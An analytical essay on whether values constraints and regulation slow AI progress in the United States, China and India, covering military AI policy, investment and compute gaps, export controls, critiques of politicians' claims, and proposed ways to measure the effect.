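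India's armed forces published a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in October 2024. Its five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. It sets out what developers and evaluators should test, but doesn't prohibit any class of weapon. India has been wary of international limits. In December 2023 it was one of four countries to vote against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, while the United States voted in favour and China abstained. India abstained on the 2024 resolution. Its diplomats wanted the subject to stay with the expert group in Geneva, considered a binding treaty premature, and had warned against widening the technology gap between states. The United States, which had supported the 2023 resolution, voted against the 2025 one.

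### Speed, control and error

Supporters of the Pentagon's position argue that restraint in one country helps its rivals. A drone that needs a human's permission to attack can't do so if the enemy jams its radio link, while a drone that can decide for itself still can. If China fielded large numbers of such autonomous drones and the United States did not, better American language models would be little help. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter important technology creates a risk in combat even if the supplier intends no sabotage. That risk is a good reason to have several suppliers or to own the model outright, but it is a weaker argument against human control, since a government can require human control in its own rules.

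People who favour checks reply that an unreliable weapon is a military problem too. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American Navy jet, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. A working check on each target would have slowed the batteries slightly and might have saved both aircraft. But Patriots are designed to stop missiles that arrive within seconds or minutes, so a check that took too long could also have led to deaths. The right amount of checking depends on the time available, and an army usually has far longer to assess a building than an incoming missile.

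The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 made this problem more urgent. Maven helped the American military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is an average of one target every 86 seconds. If 20 teams had shared the work evenly around the clock, each would have had about 29 minutes per target.

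One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian town of Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly used Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision on a strike, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

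The military therefore did use an AI system in the campaign, but it has not been established that AI chose the school or caused anyone to misidentify it. If the main fault was old intelligence, a person checking recent images might have caught the error whether or not AI had proposed the target. Anthropic's two limits would probably not have prevented the strike, because they concerned surveillance of Americans and weapons that act without a human decision. The case is a stronger argument for checking individual targets, with enough time to do so properly, than for suppliers' restrictions.

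### The agreement in Geneva

A limit that applied to every army would answer the objection that restraint helps rivals. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The governments did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

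The agreement doesn't yet restrict any army, so it has had no effect on the balance between the three countries. Even a binding treaty would be hard to enforce. A drone that needs human approval to fire may look exactly like one that doesn't, and an army could remove that requirement with a software update. A government that followed the rules would have to trust that its rivals had not done this.

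## Separating the effect of values from other causes of the gap

The gap between countries does not by itself show what a values constraint did, because the countries differ in many ways besides their rules, and all three have constraints of their own. People often credit American freedoms when the United States is ahead and blame American rules when China is catching up, but the gap does not prove either conclusion.

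China's lag of four to eight months is a total, and very different causes could add up to it. Here are three invented explanations of a six-month lag, in months:

| Effect on China's lag | Explanation A | Explanation B | Explanation C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less money and computing power | +6 | +12 | +3 |
| Chinese values constraints | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| American values constraints | −1 | −5 | −1 |
| Learning from American models | 0 | −2 | 0 |
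| Total lag | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If explanation B is true, the United States would be 11 months ahead without its own constraints. If C is true, China's constraints are the largest cause of its lag. Measuring the lag more precisely wouldn't show which explanation is right, since they all predict a six-month lag.

Adding India to the comparison raises the number of independent gaps only from one to two, so researchers could work out the effects of at most two causes, even with perfect measurements. There are many more causes than that, and no one has measured India's lag.

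Following the same countries over time helps only if one cause changes while the others stay the same. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department introduced a new rule against Chinese developers while American AI companies were also clamping down on them, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell which of these measures was responsible, let alone whether Chinese content rules contributed.

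### Money

American AI companies attracted $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, 23 times the $12.4 billion that went to Chinese companies and 70 times the $4.1 billion that went to Indian ones. But 2025 was an exceptional year. American investment grew by 160% and Chinese investment by 32%, which implies that American investment was only about 12 times Chinese investment in 2024.

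The figures also leave out government money. China's state invests through guidance funds, which are meant to earn a return while serving the government's priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. It puts American public spending on AI contracts and grants at about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024. Adding these sums to each country's private investment since 2013 gives $778 billion for the United States and $316 billion for China, or about 2.5 to 1. This ratio is rough because the periods differ and some of the Chinese money may be counted twice.

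The figures also exclude what large companies spend on their own data centres. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts Microsoft's spending at about $80 billion in 2025 and Alibaba's planned spending at over $53 billion across three years. Microsoft was therefore spending about four and a half times as much per year. The size of the American advantage depends heavily on what one counts, but it is large on every measure.

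Investment isn't entirely separate from values, however. In *Competing Values Will Shape US-China AI Race* (2024), Valerie Shen and Jim Kessler of the American think tank Third Way write that a crackdown on Chinese technology companies, which began in 2020 partly for political reasons, wiped out $1.1 trillion and shook foreign investors' confidence. If the crackdown caused some of today's shortage of investment in China, a researcher who treated investment as a separate cause would underestimate the harm done by Chinese constraints.

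### Computing power

The difference in computing power is easier to see, in some cases literally. For *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, as follows:

1. The researchers identified the cooling units in satellite images. From their type, size and number, they estimated that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computing equipment.
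2. They looked for signs that the buildings were running, such as water vapour above a cooling tower and moving fans. Three of the four appeared to be in use.
3. They used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out what was inside, which came to about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones.
4. They converted these into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. The result was 81,000, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

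Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Because the Chinese figure is uncertain, the true percentage could be between 3% and 12%.

One site in each country is a poor guide to national totals. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang puts the American advantage at roughly seven to one, and Parrack (2026) puts it at nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*. The gap in chip production is wider. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will make a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026, each with about a seventh of the performance, so Nvidia's chips will provide roughly 25 times as much computing power in total. That ratio exaggerates the difference between the countries, because Nvidia sells chips worldwide and Chinese companies also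 use them.

A rough calculation converts these ratios into months. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At fourfold growth, a country with a seventh of its rival's compute would be about 17 months behind (log 7 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.4 years), and one with a ninth would be about 19 months behind. Both figures are much larger than China's measured lag.

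Compute alone could therefore explain why China is behind, without any effect from Chinese censorship. The difference in compute would predict a lag about a year longer than the actual one. Chinese developers may have made up that year by using their chips more efficiently, renting computing power abroad, or learning a great deal from American models. American companies also use many of their chips to serve customers, which leaves fewer for training. But the calculation can't rule out explanation B, that American values constraints also slowed the leaders.

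Parrack argues that this advantage in compute gives the United States room to slow its frontier development. As AI gets better at research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments, so more compute increasingly means faster progress. Parrack considers the objections that China might pool its compute when American companies couldn't, and that export controls might fail during the slowdown.

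These advantages also reinforce each other. Wang explains that American laboratories earn more money, which helps them hire talented engineers from around the world, and that Chinese researchers come partly for the greater access to compute. A small delay might grow in such a cycle, making it very hard to say how much of a later gap came from the original cause.

### Export controls

American export controls work partly by preventing China from making the most powerful chips itself. They restrict sales of the lithography machines that print the smallest circuits, so Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Somala and Bye think Chinese substitutes for these machines probably won't appear until after 2030, and that Huawei will remain about four years behind Nvidia until then.

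Chinese developers confirm that they are short of compute. DeepSeek wrote in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that its model knew less about the world than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. The admission is credible, since DeepSeek had little to gain from it, but DeepSeek didn't say why it had used less. Brookings attributes the shortage to both export controls and limited capital. Even without the controls, a start-up would still have to pay for the chips.

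Moonshot has given a rare estimate, in months, of how losing overseas computing power would affect its progress. It expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses access completely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would progress at half its previous speed and fall six months further behind in a year. However, this is a worst-case forecast, and Moonshot has an interest in keeping its access.

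There is also evidence that Chinese companies can work around the controls. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, found that leading Chinese laboratories were using restricted chips and that Tencent could run its Hunyuan-Large model on Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that was still legal to sell to China. They concluded that more efficient software and methods had eroded the American advantage. That is plausible, but engineers who spend months adapting a model to weaker chips have less time for other work.

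A Chinese state research institute claims in its 2026 index of AI innovation that leading Chinese models were on average 30.4% more efficient than American ones, as reported in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026). The institute divided each model's score on an intelligence index by the compute used to train it. This measure favours small models, because scores rise much more slowly than compute. In a hypothetical example, a model that scores 50 with 100 units of compute has a ratio of 0.5, while one that scores 45 with 50 units has a ratio of 0.9. The second model looks 80% more efficient even if its developers used the same methods. The institute acknowledged that China still had less computing power and that the gap in venture capital had widened.

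The controls may have changed how Chinese developers work as well as how fast. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted forks, which are copies of a project's code that programmers make to modify it. Around major American policy events, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. After the chip controls of October 2022, Chinese researchers also focused more on methods that save compute.

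Subtracting the American increase from the Chinese one leaves 0.131. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both countries equally, but not of events that affected China more. For example, ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the 2022 controls, and Chinese developers couldn't officially use it, so they had another reason to turn to open models. Forks also measure interest, not progress. But if the controls did encourage openness, anyone who credits China's progress to a belief in open science is partly crediting a response to American policy.

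The effect of US chip controls may also change over time. Experts in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) said that tighter restrictions reduce access to chips in the short term but give Beijing more reason to speed up its own chip industry. The controls have probably slowed China's developers so far, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many months of the gap they account for.

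### Four public claims

Politicians and commentators rarely address these difficulties when they say that values help or harm a country. To make a useful claim about speed, they would need to estimate the size of the effect, account for the rival's constraints, explain what would have happened otherwise, and give evidence.

When Trump launched his AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, he said Biden's order had established a "toxic diversity, equity, and inclusion ideology" and that "you immediately knew that was the end of your" AI development, according to Brookings' *Trump’s executive orders politicize AI* (2025). Taken literally, the claim that the order ended AI development is false. The order was in force throughout 2024, when private investment in American AI was about $110 billion and American companies still had the world's best models. Its provisions on discrimination focused particularly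 on the government's own use of AI.

Trump's best defence is that he was giving a speech and didn't mean it literally. He might have meant that equity rules distract engineers and make products worse. Google's trouble with Gemini's images gives this some support, although Google imposed that rule on itself. Even this weaker claim would need an estimate of how much harm the rules do, because spoiling one feature for six months is far less serious than ending development.

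Daniel Cochrane and Autumn Dorsey of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, made a fuller argument in a 2025 Washington Examiner article, *‘Green computing’ and woke AI is a gift to China*. They say that training models to promote equity makes them less accurate and useful, and that limits on carbon emissions could leave Western companies short of energy. They don't estimate how many months of delay either would cause. They concede that heavy censorship "may slow down development" in China.

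Their argument about content is narrower than the headline claim. They argue that "woke" models would reduce Western companies' advantage over Chinese ones, which also have to distort the truth. This is a reasonable argument about what customers want, and tests show that Chinese models refuse more political questions. But it doesn't show that developers of "woke" models fall behind in research. The argument about energy could matter more, because an electricity shortage would limit compute, which has a large effect on progress. But their only evidence is how much energy AI needs, such as 50 gigawatt-hours to train GPT-4. They don't identify a data centre that a climate target delayed or prevented.

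In the January 2025 post that Abiri quotes, Sacks said Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies". He also wrongly dismissed the idea that China had similar constraints. He implied that American companies would have done better without the order, but he named no model that would have come out sooner. He posted this on the day DeepSeek's app reached first place in Apple's American app store. DeepSeek's success was good evidence that a Chinese company was close behind, but not that the order's reporting requirement had held back its American competitors.

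In Sacks's defence, companies respond to rules they expect as well as those already in force. If developers took the order as a sign that licences would follow, they might have cancelled projects before anyone required them to. Investors' messages or internal plans from 2024 could show whether this happened, but he didn't cite any.

Shen and Kessler argued in 2024 that democratic values instead give the United States advantages over China. Their argument covers both sides far more fully than the other three claims do. They think predictable law and free markets encourage investment, while arbitrary crackdowns in China discourage it. But they concede that China can plan and regulate faster, and that its companies can collect more personal data because Chinese people object less.

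However, they give no estimate of how much faster American AI develops as a result. They don't connect the $1.1 trillion lost in the Chinese crackdown, which was a fall in companies' market value, to any delay in AI. Their argument that America's diverse population provides better training data is weak, since developers everywhere can train on text from other countries. Their best defence is that nobody could run an experiment on institutions, which act slowly and on everything at once. This is true, but it should make anyone less confident about how institutions affect a race measured in months.

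| Claim | Size of the effect | Rival's constraints | Counterfactual | Evidence about speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump on equity rules | "The end" of development | Not mentioned | None | None |
| Washington Examiner on "woke" AI | None | Mentioned | None | None |
| Sacks on Biden's order | None | Mentioned, but wrongly denied | Implied | None |
| Shen and Kessler on democratic values | None | Discussed in detail | None | Indirect |

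Critics of Trump's policies also make the mistake of claiming effects without giving figures. Brookings does this when it says that his order against "woke" AI will harm innovation most at small developers.

Governments have to make decisions before perfect evidence exists, as all these authors could point out, and keeping a rule is as much a decision as removing it. This is a good reason to act on a rough estimate, but not to leave one out. If Sacks had written that the order probably delayed American companies by one to three weeks, readers could have compared that with the American lead and asked how he knew.

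### How researchers could measure the effect

The cleanest test of an alignment tax is to train the same model with and without a content rule. Perplexity's work on R1 could not provide this comparison. Researchers would need several models of each kind, because two training runs can give slightly different results by chance. They would also need many questions. If a model answers 80% of 500 questions correctly, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, so a one-point loss could easily go undetected. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 6,000 questions.

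Using small models would make the test affordable, and repeating it at several sizes would show whether the loss shrinks as models grow. But the test wouldn't measure the time staff spend on a rule or the time a company waits for approval.

To estimate those effects, researchers could compare places where rules start at different times. Suppose one American state regulates AI in lending, and the share of its banks using AI rises from 20% to 26%. In similar states without the rule, it rises from 20% to 30%. The estimated effect of the rule is 6 − 10 = −4 percentage points. This assumes that AI use would have risen equally in all these states without the rule, which researchers can partly check by comparing trends in the years before it began.

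The method works better for studying diffusion than frontier research. OpenAI doesn't train a separate model for each state, so a California rule that delayed its next model would delay it everywhere, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Researchers could instead compare companies just above and just below the $500 million revenue threshold in California's SB 53. But very few companies near that threshold train large models, and some might change their behaviour to stay below it.

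Visa lotteries avoid many of these problems because chance decides the outcome. Frontier laboratories may have too few lottery applicants for a study of each company's progress, but researchers could follow the applicants themselves. After five years, they could count how many of those who lost worked for the same employer abroad, for another American company or for a Chinese one. This would show whether losing the lottery only moves an applicant abroad or also helps a rival. Since the lottery now favours better-paid applicants, researchers would have to compare people who had the same odds of winning.

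Companies probably already have the most useful evidence about frontier models in their files. A company could record when it finished a model, when each review began and ended, and when everything else was ready for release. Suppose a safety review runs from 10 February to 15 March, but the engineers don't finish the app until 8 March. The review takes 33 days but delays the release by only seven. Without the app's completion date, a critic could blame the rule for all 33 days.

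The records should also include staff hours, compute, and whether the review delayed the next training run. Companies have reasons to exaggerate the burden of rules they dislike and to understate the burden of rules they chose. An outside auditor should therefore have access to records that employees made at the time, before anyone argued about the rule.

Estimating the effect on the lead would require similar records from China. Its regulator presumably knows when each company applied to open a service to the public. If it published those dates and the approval dates, anyone could calculate how long DeepSeek and Moonshot waited.
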